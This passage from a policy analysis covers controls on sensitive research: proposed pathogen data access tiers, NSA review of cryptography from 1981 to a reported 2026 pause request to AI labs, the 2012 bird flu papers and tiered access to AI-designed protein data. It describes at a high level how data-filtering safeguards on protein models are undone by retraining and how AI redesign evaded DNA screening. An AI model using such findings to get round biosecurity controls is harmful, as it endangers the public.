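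The average combines very different results for different kinds of virus. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the largest model's score fell by 0.342. In the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018. In a related test, Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering reduced performance most on the families that unfiltered models handled well, so the influenza result may partly mean that there was little ability to lose. The experiment gives hardly any support for the BDLs in the case of influenza, which is among the most likely causes of a future pandemic.

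The protection was also easy to undo. Further training on the excluded viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost, even in the largest model. Larger models cost more to retrain, and the retrained models performed slightly worse on other proteins, but neither effect would be much of a deterrent.

This result can support either side of the dispute over data controls. It shows that leaving viral data out of an open model achieves little if anyone can download the same data and retrain the model on it. That is a good argument for controlling the data itself, as Bloomfield and colleagues want to do. Two of them, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also worked on the experiment. But the viral proteins in the experiment came from a public database, and the BDL rules would apply only to newly created data, so they would not stop someone from repeating the retraining.

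Pannu accepts that outsiders can retrain models on data that is already online. The proposal concentrates on new data because nobody can withdraw what is already public. It relies on pathogen data being expensive and difficult to produce, whereas computing power and coding ability are now widely available. This argument is much stronger for functional data than for sequences. A new viral sequence adds little to the enormous public archives, so BDL-1 would impose controls on the largest number of researchers for the smallest benefit. By contrast, a large set of measurements of how mutations change a human virus may have no public equivalent.

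Nobody has yet shown that functional data makes the difference to AI models that Bloomfield and colleagues assume in the higher levels. The experiments with Evo 2 and the protein models removed or restored sequences, not measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will function. They write that the framework "would require revision" if models can learn enough from large quantities of sequences, and they ask for systematic tests that add and remove particular datasets.

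### Can anyone identify the risky data?

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had raised a more basic objection, which is that it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Scientists therefore can't identify in advance the data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting that a virus will become more virulent but still let it predict that a vaccine made from a harmless virus is safe. The main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which the report described as impractical and more likely to hinder research, because the best models learn from all available data.

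The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American group of academic and industrial researchers, has similarly warned that withholding data could make useful models worse. The protein experiment partly addresses both concerns. Even an exclusion as broad as every viral protein barely worsened predictions about other proteins. But it did worsen predictions about viruses, and vaccine designers need those predictions as much as an attacker would.

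The BDL scheme tries to avoid this problem by restricting who can use the data instead of excluding it from every model. Approved vaccine researchers could still train on BDL-4 data, and anyone could train on BDL-0. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Pannu told Axios, but not through anonymous, untraceable downloads. Because the scheme sorts data by category, nobody has to identify individual data points. The National Academies' objection still applies to the categories, though, because a model might learn something dangerous from an apparently harmless combination of BDL-0 datasets.

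The National Academies preferred monitoring biological data to restricting it in advance. Their report recommended that the Defense Department and the government's AI testing unit continuously track which biological datasets exist and how good they are, as a warning of what models might soon be able to do. It also wanted federal agencies to create more high-quality biological data for AI and make it public. Monitoring burdens researchers far less than requiring them to log in and undergo committee review. But by the time officials notice that a public dataset has made models dangerous, people will already have copied it.

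Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controls could make open models easier to release. If the data needed to retrain a model for harm is hard to get, a developer has less reason to worry about publishing the weights. Sorting and labelling data for these controls could also improve its quality, which would help approved users train better models. Both benefits are plausible, but the first depends on how much of the necessary data is already public.

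### Working inside a trusted research environment

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems where approved researchers can analyse data but not remove it. Several already hold health records. OpenSAFELY in England lets researchers study patients' records without downloading them, and the United States used a similar system, the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, for records from the pandemic.

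Suppose a university group wants to use restricted measurements of a human virus to train a model that helps choose vaccine targets. The work would go roughly like this:

1. The researchers and their university sign an agreement that limits them to an approved project. They may also have to take training in biosecurity.
2. The group sends its code to the environment, which runs it on isolated machines with no incoming internet connection. By default these hold only the data the project needs, in summarised form where possible.
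3. The system records what the researchers do and looks for unusual behaviour. It may also contain decoys, such as a protein that could never fold, so that anyone who opens one sets off an alarm.
4. Before results leave, reviewers check them for private information and for dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions or advice on improving a virus.

The group could then publish its general findings, but it could not release the model's weights if it had trained the model on high-hazard data. Withholding the weights would make the work harder for other scientists to check, as the NIH's limits on models trained on controlled human genomes do. A hospital that wanted to use the model would also have to apply for access.

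Existing environments may not be able to handle this kind of training. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their examples come from outside large-scale AI, and that big training runs might need special computer clusters or a partnership with a cloud company. Some security methods are also immature. Watermarks in genetic data are hard to preserve when people edit the data, and recognising users by how they type takes months of observation. Hiding sensitive data from researchers while they work on it "may be very difficult or impossible".

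The NIH's All of Us programme holds health and genetic data from American volunteers, and more than 1,000 institutions had signed its agreements by December 2024. It approves researchers rather than individual requests for data. Researchers must take a course, pass an examination and publish a description of every study. They may build a model inside the system but can't take it out, and they may not use the data to train outside models. Because of these restrictions, the National Academies doubted that the programme was a suitable template for governing the biological data used to train AI, but they thought it showed that the whole process, from data to finished tool, could run inside a closed system.

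A small laboratory could not afford to build such a system. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared platform, and user fees would cover some of the running costs.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Congress would also create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the classification rules and revise them as the science changed. The head of a laboratory would classify an experiment's data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment.

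The rules are supposed to be objective. A rule might specify the family of viruses it covers, the properties an experiment measures and the amount of data that triggers it. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies on dual-use research for relying on scientists to say whether they have "reasonably anticipated" a more infectious pathogen, since two honest biologists can answer differently. Their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase to describe what an AI system might learn. They recognise that the Board would have to make these definitions more exact.

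The boundary between BDL-3 and BDL-4 could be hard to apply. Data belongs in BDL-4 if it comes from variants that are more dangerous than natural strains, but laboratories often run experiments to find out whether a variant is more dangerous. A rule based on what the experiment measures would let a laboratory know its obligations beforehand, but it would also restrict some data that turned out to be harmless.

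The US government's latest policy on dangerous pathogen research had the same problem with wording. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that its vagueness would confuse researchers about which studies the government would support, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

Researchers would get a guaranteed deadline for decisions on classification and access, and could appeal to an independent body. These protections respond to complaints that NIH decisions on access to human genomes are slow and difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposal would also take the final say away from the NIH because an agency that funds research may be too close to the scientists it regulates. It does not specify how many days a committee would have to decide, or the penalty for posting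 restricted data.

Private companies would have to follow the same rules as universities. American biosafety policy has mostly worked through grants, so a company that takes no federal money can ignore it. The new federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The nonprofit, which works to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction, wants Congress to close the gap.

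Applying the access levels to everyone makes them more effective but harder to defend in court. A federal law that prevented a company's scientists from posting their own measurements would closely resemble a prior restraint. The government would have a better case than it would for restricting AI research in general, because it could point to a specific kind of data and a familiar danger, and researchers could still share the data with approved colleagues. But it would need evidence that the data makes models dangerous, and that evidence is missing for functional data.

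If Congress does not act, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the NIH start with rules for its own grantees. This would be quicker, and the NIH did the same for genetic engineering in the 1970s. But without a statute, such rules would conflict with NSDD-189. Grantees could also lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls, and could then need a licence for a foreign student even though the restriction was meant to apply equally to everyone.

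### RAND's recommendations and adoption so far

In August 2026, RAND, a policy research organisation where two of the proposal's authors work, supported tiered access to data. Its report covers attacks at least ten times as bad as COVID-19 and recommends nine measures to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the report's lead author, Steph Guerra, worried most about open-source tools and data, including those from universities, because drug companies already keep much of their data private. Guerra wanted large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with the "most misuse-relevant datasets" reserved for legitimate scientists. She did not think most of the dangerous thresholds had been crossed yet.

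According to the summary of RAND's report in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker with little training, but a state programme can mostly get round such barriers, so governments have to deter it. The same seems true of pathogen data, since a government with good laboratories could make its own measurements, while a lone attacker would have to find someone else's.

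Data controls are also less effective if general-purpose models can do the same work as models trained on the controlled data. In the week of the RAND report, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a step in developing drugs. The company does not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model. Developers who release their models' weights can't restrict access in this way. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, an NTI report from January 2026, proposed tiers of access to biological tools based on each tool's risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats this as a complement to the data proposal. The two proposals fit together fairly well, because restricting a tool does little if anyone can get the data and train another.

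As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have adopted the BDLs or created a Pathogen Data Board. On 18 August, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, still recommended a federal office for biological data and wider use of access controls based on sensitivity. The NIH proposed new biosafety rules that month for the institutions it supports. The scope in its *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (NIH, 2026) lists disease-causing agents, genetically modified organisms and toxins, but not data from experiments on them. The closest existing measures are voluntary, such as the tiered access that one group of researchers arranged for data on AI-designed proteins.

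According to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, American laboratories generate most of the data in the higher levels. If that is right, American rules alone would have some effect, and the controls would come closer to passing the Corson panel's sole-source test than most controls on AI research do. That advantage would last only until laboratories elsewhere made and posted similar measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

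## Voluntary review of cryptography research, 1981 to 2026

Congress would have to pass a law before the pathogen scheme could bind everyone. A government can also ask researchers for restraint, as the US government has done for decades in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In 1981 a panel that included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, proposed that academics send the agency their papers before publication. According to several news organisations, the NSA asked leading AI companies in late 2026 to pause a whole line of research.

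### The 1977 letter and the Davida order

Until the 1970s the NSA did almost all cryptography research in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. Other academics soon began working in the field.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the organization, which ran many of the relevant journals and conferences. He warned that publishing cryptographic research could violate the ITAR, the export rules for military items, because foreigners would read it. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the warning as unofficial and links it to a conference talk by Hellman's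 group. The group consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead that October, but Hellman presented his students' papers himself to spare the students the legal risk.

The warning had a weak legal basis. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the ITAR were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas.

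George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, designed an encryption device with an NSF grant and applied for a patent on it. In April 1978 the patent office responded with an order under the Invention Secrecy Act, which meant Davida could be imprisoned for discussing his research with colleagues. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. A similar order on a voice scrambler designed by four private inventors in Seattle lasted until October.

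The NSA also tried to influence who paid for the research. In July and August 1980 its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the NSF about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA encryption. According to the National Academies, the NSA had decided that openly publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. The NSA proposed that both men contact it about funding instead. As their sponsor, it would have had the power to set terms on publication.

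In December 1980, a report by the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) devoted more than 50 pages to public cryptography. It also covered invention secrecy and nuclear Restricted Data.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had argued publicly in 1979 that unrestricted publication could damage the NSA's ability to read foreign communications. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Davida, Hellman, Baum and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but in February 1981 recommended a voluntary system, as an experiment.

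Under the plan, the NSA would invite authors to send it manuscripts on cryptography before publication. If it wanted a change, a deletion or a delay, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member advisory committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names suggested by the National Academy of Sciences. Neither authors nor publishers would have to accept the result.

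Davida dissented because he thought restraints would weaken research that banks, hospitals and other civilian users of computers needed for their own security. He also thought the restraints would spread into neighbouring parts of mathematics and computer science, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of other countries. The Corson panel reached much the same conclusion about science in general a year later.

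He made a good point about neighbouring fields. Public-key cryptography had grown out of number theory and the study of hard computing problems, so a mathematician could easily write a relevant paper without thinking of it as cryptography. A voluntary scheme would miss that paper, and a compulsory one would have to cover much ordinary mathematics to catch it.

### Why the scheme faded

The number of papers submitted under the scheme and the number of changes the NSA requested are both uncertain. Even firm counts would be hard to interpret, because a small number of objections could mean that the NSA was restrained or that researchers with sensitive results did not submit them.

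The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that the voluntary system "has failed" and called for legislation. The system probably declined because the field grew and became international. Cryptographers founded an international association in 1982 and held regular conferences in Europe as well as America. Many authors were not American and had little reason to consult the NSA.

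In January 1987, at the Army's request, the patent office put a secrecy order on a method of proving identity. Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had devised the method and had already presented it at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days of learning of the problem, reportedly with the NSA's help.

Two years later the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, on encryption software. Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. A reviewer then gave a copy of the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet. In the 1990s the government relied mainly on export controls over encryption software, which Daniel Bernstein challenged in court.

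### What Anthropic published in 2026

AI models have since become good at finding weaknesses in codes. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two results its researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affects any system in use.

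The timing strengthened the case for open publication. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that the world is moving from older public-key systems to "post-quantum" ones, which are based on different mathematical problems. Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at testing codes. If researchers find a flaw in a candidate like HAWK now, its designers can repair or abandon it before the flaw affects everyone who installs it.

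Publication also lets outsiders check the work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explained that the HAWK result was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code to see whether it worked. The AES result was harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

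Anthropic published more cryptographic research on 30 November, this time on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

The companies handled another set of findings very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

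They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have also tightened security around their strongest models and are adding safeguards to prevent their customers' models and their internal ones from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The government had already confirmed the outline on 2 December, when the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the civilian cybersecurity agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. They did not identify the affected systems.

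Whether a result is published or withheld seems to depend on whether anyone relies on the cryptography in question. This is a fairly sensible rule, similar to how security researchers treat software bugs, which they often report privately so that the maker can fix them first. A flaw in the underlying mathematics takes much longer to deal with because there may be no single maker and no quick repair. The companies have not set a date for publishing the withheld results.

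### The reported request to pause

None of these statements mentions a request to stop research. That part of the story comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

*The New York Times* broke the story on 3 December, as Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounts. Three days later came VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an exclusive for Axios. Reuters followed with a report based on two sources, which appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The three accounts agree on the main point but differ in the details:

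| | New York Times | Axios | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the request | The NSA | The Trump administration | The NSA |
| Companies involved | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What officials wanted | A pause, with further work confined to a small team coordinating with the NSA | A pause | A pause, with stricter rules under discussion |
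| Whether the companies paused | Yes | Unclear whether all did | Yes, Anthropic since October and Google in November |

According to VandeHei, private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had told the NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, that they were advancing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

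The rules under discussion would go further than a pause. Reuters' sources said that people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and that the NSA might see any significant finding first. The NSA had shared its proposals with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

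On 8 December, the NSA denied "slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", in a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency said it was working with the companies to defend against foreign intelligence services that were targeting the companies' models, research and people. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) also described the agency as disputing the reports of a pause.

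The quoted statement does not directly address whether the NSA asked for a pause. An official could believe that pausing one sensitive subject does not slow technology in general, so the denial and the anonymous accounts may both be accurate. The companies' joint statement neither announced nor denied a pause. Anthropic's paper of 30 November is compatible with a pause that began in October if the company had finished the research by October, or if the pause did not cover lattices.

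Officials probably asked for a pause, since three news organisations reported it and none of the companies has publicly contradicted them. It is much less certain how fully each company complied.

### Theft and the time needed to replace old encryption

The best reason to withhold the findings is that replacing encryption is slow. The NSA warned operators of national security systems that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware, which may be difficult or impossible to update. Owners of devices that can't be updated would have to buy new ones. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have many engineers and a strong reason to hurry, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. They had previously planned to take several years.

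Publishing the details now would help attackers immediately, while most defenders could not act on them for months or years. A short general warning gives defenders nearly everything they need, because the remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards whatever the flaw is.

The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Upgrading a system does not protect messages that somebody has already copied, so withholding the findings until systems are upgraded can at best delay an adversary from reading those messages.

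The main argument for going further and pausing the research is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to advance its own code-breaking. A cryptographic finding may be easy to steal because it can fit on a few pages or in one researcher's memory. A pause would leave spies with no new findings to steal, but it would not stop a rival from making the same discoveries independently. Its value therefore depends on whether China is more likely to steal the next result or to find it.

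Some evidence suggests that independent discovery is likely. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which suggests that anyone with a strong enough model could find such weaknesses fairly easily. The companies did not disclose whether they had found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months. If those figures are roughly right, a long pause would use up most of the American lead.

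### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the theory of cryptography, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research that produces them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use.

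She argues that nobody can prove most practical encryption is secure, so confidence in a code comes from capable people trying and failing for years to break it. If codes are no longer tested with the most powerful tools, confidence in them will rest on weaker evidence, and so will confidence in the new standards the government wants everyone to adopt. She adds that mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research does not prevent adversaries from making similar ones.

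Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and the article discloses this commercial interest. The argument does not depend on that interest, though. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the argument approvingly in their joint statement, which suggests that they were not entirely happy with a pause.

One difficulty with her position is that continued research keeps producing dangerous findings, each of which must be guarded. Confining the work to a small team, as the NSA reportedly proposed, would reduce the risk of leaks without stopping the research, but it would also exclude most of the people able to check the results. A clearance requirement would narrow the group further, because AI companies employ many foreign experts. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

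Secrecy has already caused problems outside the companies. Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that the cryptographers who know the details have promised not to reveal them and would lose access to further information if they did. NIST, the standards agency most civilian organisations look to for advice, published one short statement that named no affected algorithms. People have therefore relied on rumours, and Soghoian worries that a panicked upgrade could be more expensive than a planned one and take important systems offline.

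He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. The NSA's two jobs conflict, since a flaw that endangers American communications may also let the agency read foreign ones. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers flaws in the mathematics of cryptography. A right to see the companies' findings first would worsen the NSA's conflict, because the agency could learn of a weakness well before the people who depend on the system.

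### When is a request voluntary?

The terms of the 1981 plan were public. An author who received an NSA request could take a disagreement to a committee and could publish anyway. No comparable terms, deadline or right of appeal are publicly known for the 2026 request.

The NSA has limited power to stop private research, because the government usually cannot classify what a company discovers at its own expense, and a secrecy order requires a patent application. But the companies also have to deal with the rest of the government. In June the Commerce Department had used an export order to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, and anyone deciding how to answer the NSA that autumn would have remembered it. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He still thinks the government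 handled the encryption problem sensibly.

Xerox was in a similar position in 1989. It could lawfully have published Merkle's paper, but it wanted to keep its government customers. The Stanford researchers, who depended on the government much less, had given their talk in 1977.

American courts distinguish persuasion by officials from coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court still treated the notices as an unconstitutional system of prior restraint because distributors reasonably took them as threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the court confirmed that officials may not use threats of legal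 action to make private companies suppress speech on the government's behalf.

Those cases might not help an AI company much. There is no public evidence that the NSA threatened anyone, and an agency may make a request even when it has powerful allies. Pausing an experiment also restricts speech less clearly than withdrawing a book does, although an order not to publish a mathematical finding would raise the same constitutional problem as other prior restraints.

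The companies may also have agreed sincerely. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue". He described who sees such work, and when, as a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make". On that view, the government is entitled to do more than ask.

A company that agrees to such a request is unlikely to challenge it in court. The people with most reason to object are employees who want to publish and outside cryptographers who want to read the results, but the NSA did not need their consent. If its draft rules became binding, they would restrict research more severely than a private request does, but researchers could dispute the published text and challenge a government decision in court.

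## Voluntary limits by journals and authors: bird flu in 2012 and AI-designed proteins in 2025

The NSA made its request to the AI companies in private. In 2011, US officials worried about two bird flu papers asked the authors and journals to leave out the details, and much of the argument that followed took place in public. The journals eventually published both papers in full. A 2025 paper on AI-designed proteins left out data and code by its authors' own choice, and they arranged for other scientists to apply for access.

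### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from one person to another. That year, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The NIH had helped to fund both groups. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

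The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government on research that could be misused, reviewed the manuscripts. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government set up a way for legitimate flu researchers to get the missing details. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting a year.

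Nobody managed to set up the sharing system. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 saw no practical way to do it quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. American law was another obstacle. Export controls might apply to details that only approved scientists could see, because those details would not count as published. Freedom of information law also made it hard for the government to promise to keep its own copies secret.

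The board reviewed revised manuscripts at the end of March and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The new versions made clearer that the viruses were less deadly than members had feared, since the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Members had also heard more about how health officials could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

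### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, an American journal, because the paper contained controlled technology under the European Union's rules on dual-use goods. He said at first that he would submit it without a licence, which could have meant prosecution. In late April he applied under protest, and the government granted the licence within days. Kawaoka did not need one, because American rules exclude fundamental research intended for publication.

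Erasmus went to court to establish that scientists do not need permission to publish. The European rules had exceptions for "basic scientific research" and for information in the public domain, but in September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled that neither applied. The judges thought the study had a practical aim, to make the virus spread through the air, and that its methods were not already public. Under that interpretation, the exception for public information does little to help scientists publish new findings.

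In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set this judgment aside without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The court reasoned that Erasmus had nothing left to gain from the case because he had received one. There is therefore no binding decision on whether a Dutch scientist in the same position would have to apply for a licence today.

The licence did not change the text of the paper and delayed it very little. But it showed that a Dutch export office could have blocked publication on its own authority, while the American board, which had spent months on the science, could only advise. If the board had kept to its first recommendation and the Dutch had refused a licence, advice that Fouchier was free to reject would in effect have become an order.

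The board's advice was influential even without the licence, because both groups depended on American research money and neither journal wanted to be responsible for a pandemic. But unlike a ministry that refuses a licence, the board had to persuade people, and the restriction ended when the board changed its mind.

### Keeping back the data on redesigned proteins

*Science* faced a similar decision in 2025 over a paper from Microsoft researchers and partners at DNA suppliers, defence contractors and other organisations. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders sometimes missed them, and that updated software caught far more.

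The project had begun in late 2023 and stayed confidential for about two years. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the paper's senior author, explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team copied how security researchers handle a newly discovered software flaw. The team told the suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers first, and did not publish until suppliers had widely adopted the updates. Anthropic and OpenAI later followed much the same rule with weaknesses in encryption, but those take far longer to fix than weaknesses in the DNA suppliers' systems.

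Even after the updates, the full methods could still help someone look for new gaps. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts on what to release. Some wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to hold more back. As a compromise, *Science* published the paper and the team gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

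IBBIS holds the material in several tiers according to how much harm it could do. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the middle of the range contains sensitive technical data, and the highest tier contains the critical software pipelines, the chains of programs that carry out the work. The Biosecurity Data Levels, proposed four months later, also sort information by hazard, but they apply to whole categories of pathogen data.

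A scientist who wants the withheld material goes through three steps:

1. The scientist tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement fitted to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it, and then receives the files.

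The scheme can declassify material once the risk has fallen. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft funds the scheme through an endowment that is meant to be permanent, modelled on the one behind Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI. Microsoft has not said how large the endowment is. Permanent funding matters because when a repository runs out of money, its owners must either release the files or leave nobody able to get them.

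More than a year after publication, there is no publicly known count of requests, approvals or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee approves almost everyone or few scientists bother to apply. Publishing annual totals would reveal nothing dangerous and would be the easiest improvement to make.

### Can other scientists still check the work?

Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to dangerous information. He argues that the scheme lets other scientists replicate and extend the study, which is true for those the committee approves. But replication also depends on people who doubt a result and want to check the data right away, and some of them will not apply. An approved scientist who finds a mistake may also be unable to show readers the evidence without breaking the agreement.

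Independence is another difficulty. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS as a contributor, and she is the paper's second author. IBBIS therefore helped to write the study and also decides who may check it, while Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, pays for those decisions. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but a sceptic whom the committee turned down would have reason to wonder whether the decision was fair, and Horvitz's account describes no right of appeal.

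These losses are modest for this paper, because its main practical use was to improve screening software, and the companies that make and use the software were partners in the project. The losses would be much greater if journals treated ordinary papers on protein design the same way, because a student in a small laboratory learns the field partly by running other people's code.

Export law could also restrict sharing, as it did in 2012. If any of the withheld material counts as controlled technology, an American partner might need a licence to share it with a foreign scientist, even one the committee had approved. This is unlikely to matter for the safest tiers.

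Withholding information achieves less if someone can rebuild the missing parts. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited published information, and warns that success would undermine controls on access. Someone who rebuilt a tool this way would also leave no record with an access committee. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) counts such records among the main benefits of managed access because they give an overseer a starting point.

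### What US policy requires of work done on a computer

No US policy on pathogen research required the team to withhold anything. US oversight of such research applies mainly to federally funded work and to physical organisms and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that there is no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the programme that regulates a list of pathogens and toxins.

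The government's 2024 policy on dangerous biological research came closest to covering the computer work. It did not require review of purely computational research, but it encouraged institutions to oversee projects that might produce models that could directly help design a dangerous pathogen. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous.

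The replacement took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has the date 20 July, and the public first saw it eight days later. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that enhances a biological agent in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or to resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. For computational work, the answer depends on what happens after the design leaves the computer:

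| Federally funded work | Treatment under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Building a model in the United States, or using one to design a new virus | Not prohibited |
| The same work by a laboratory in a country of concern | Prohibited |
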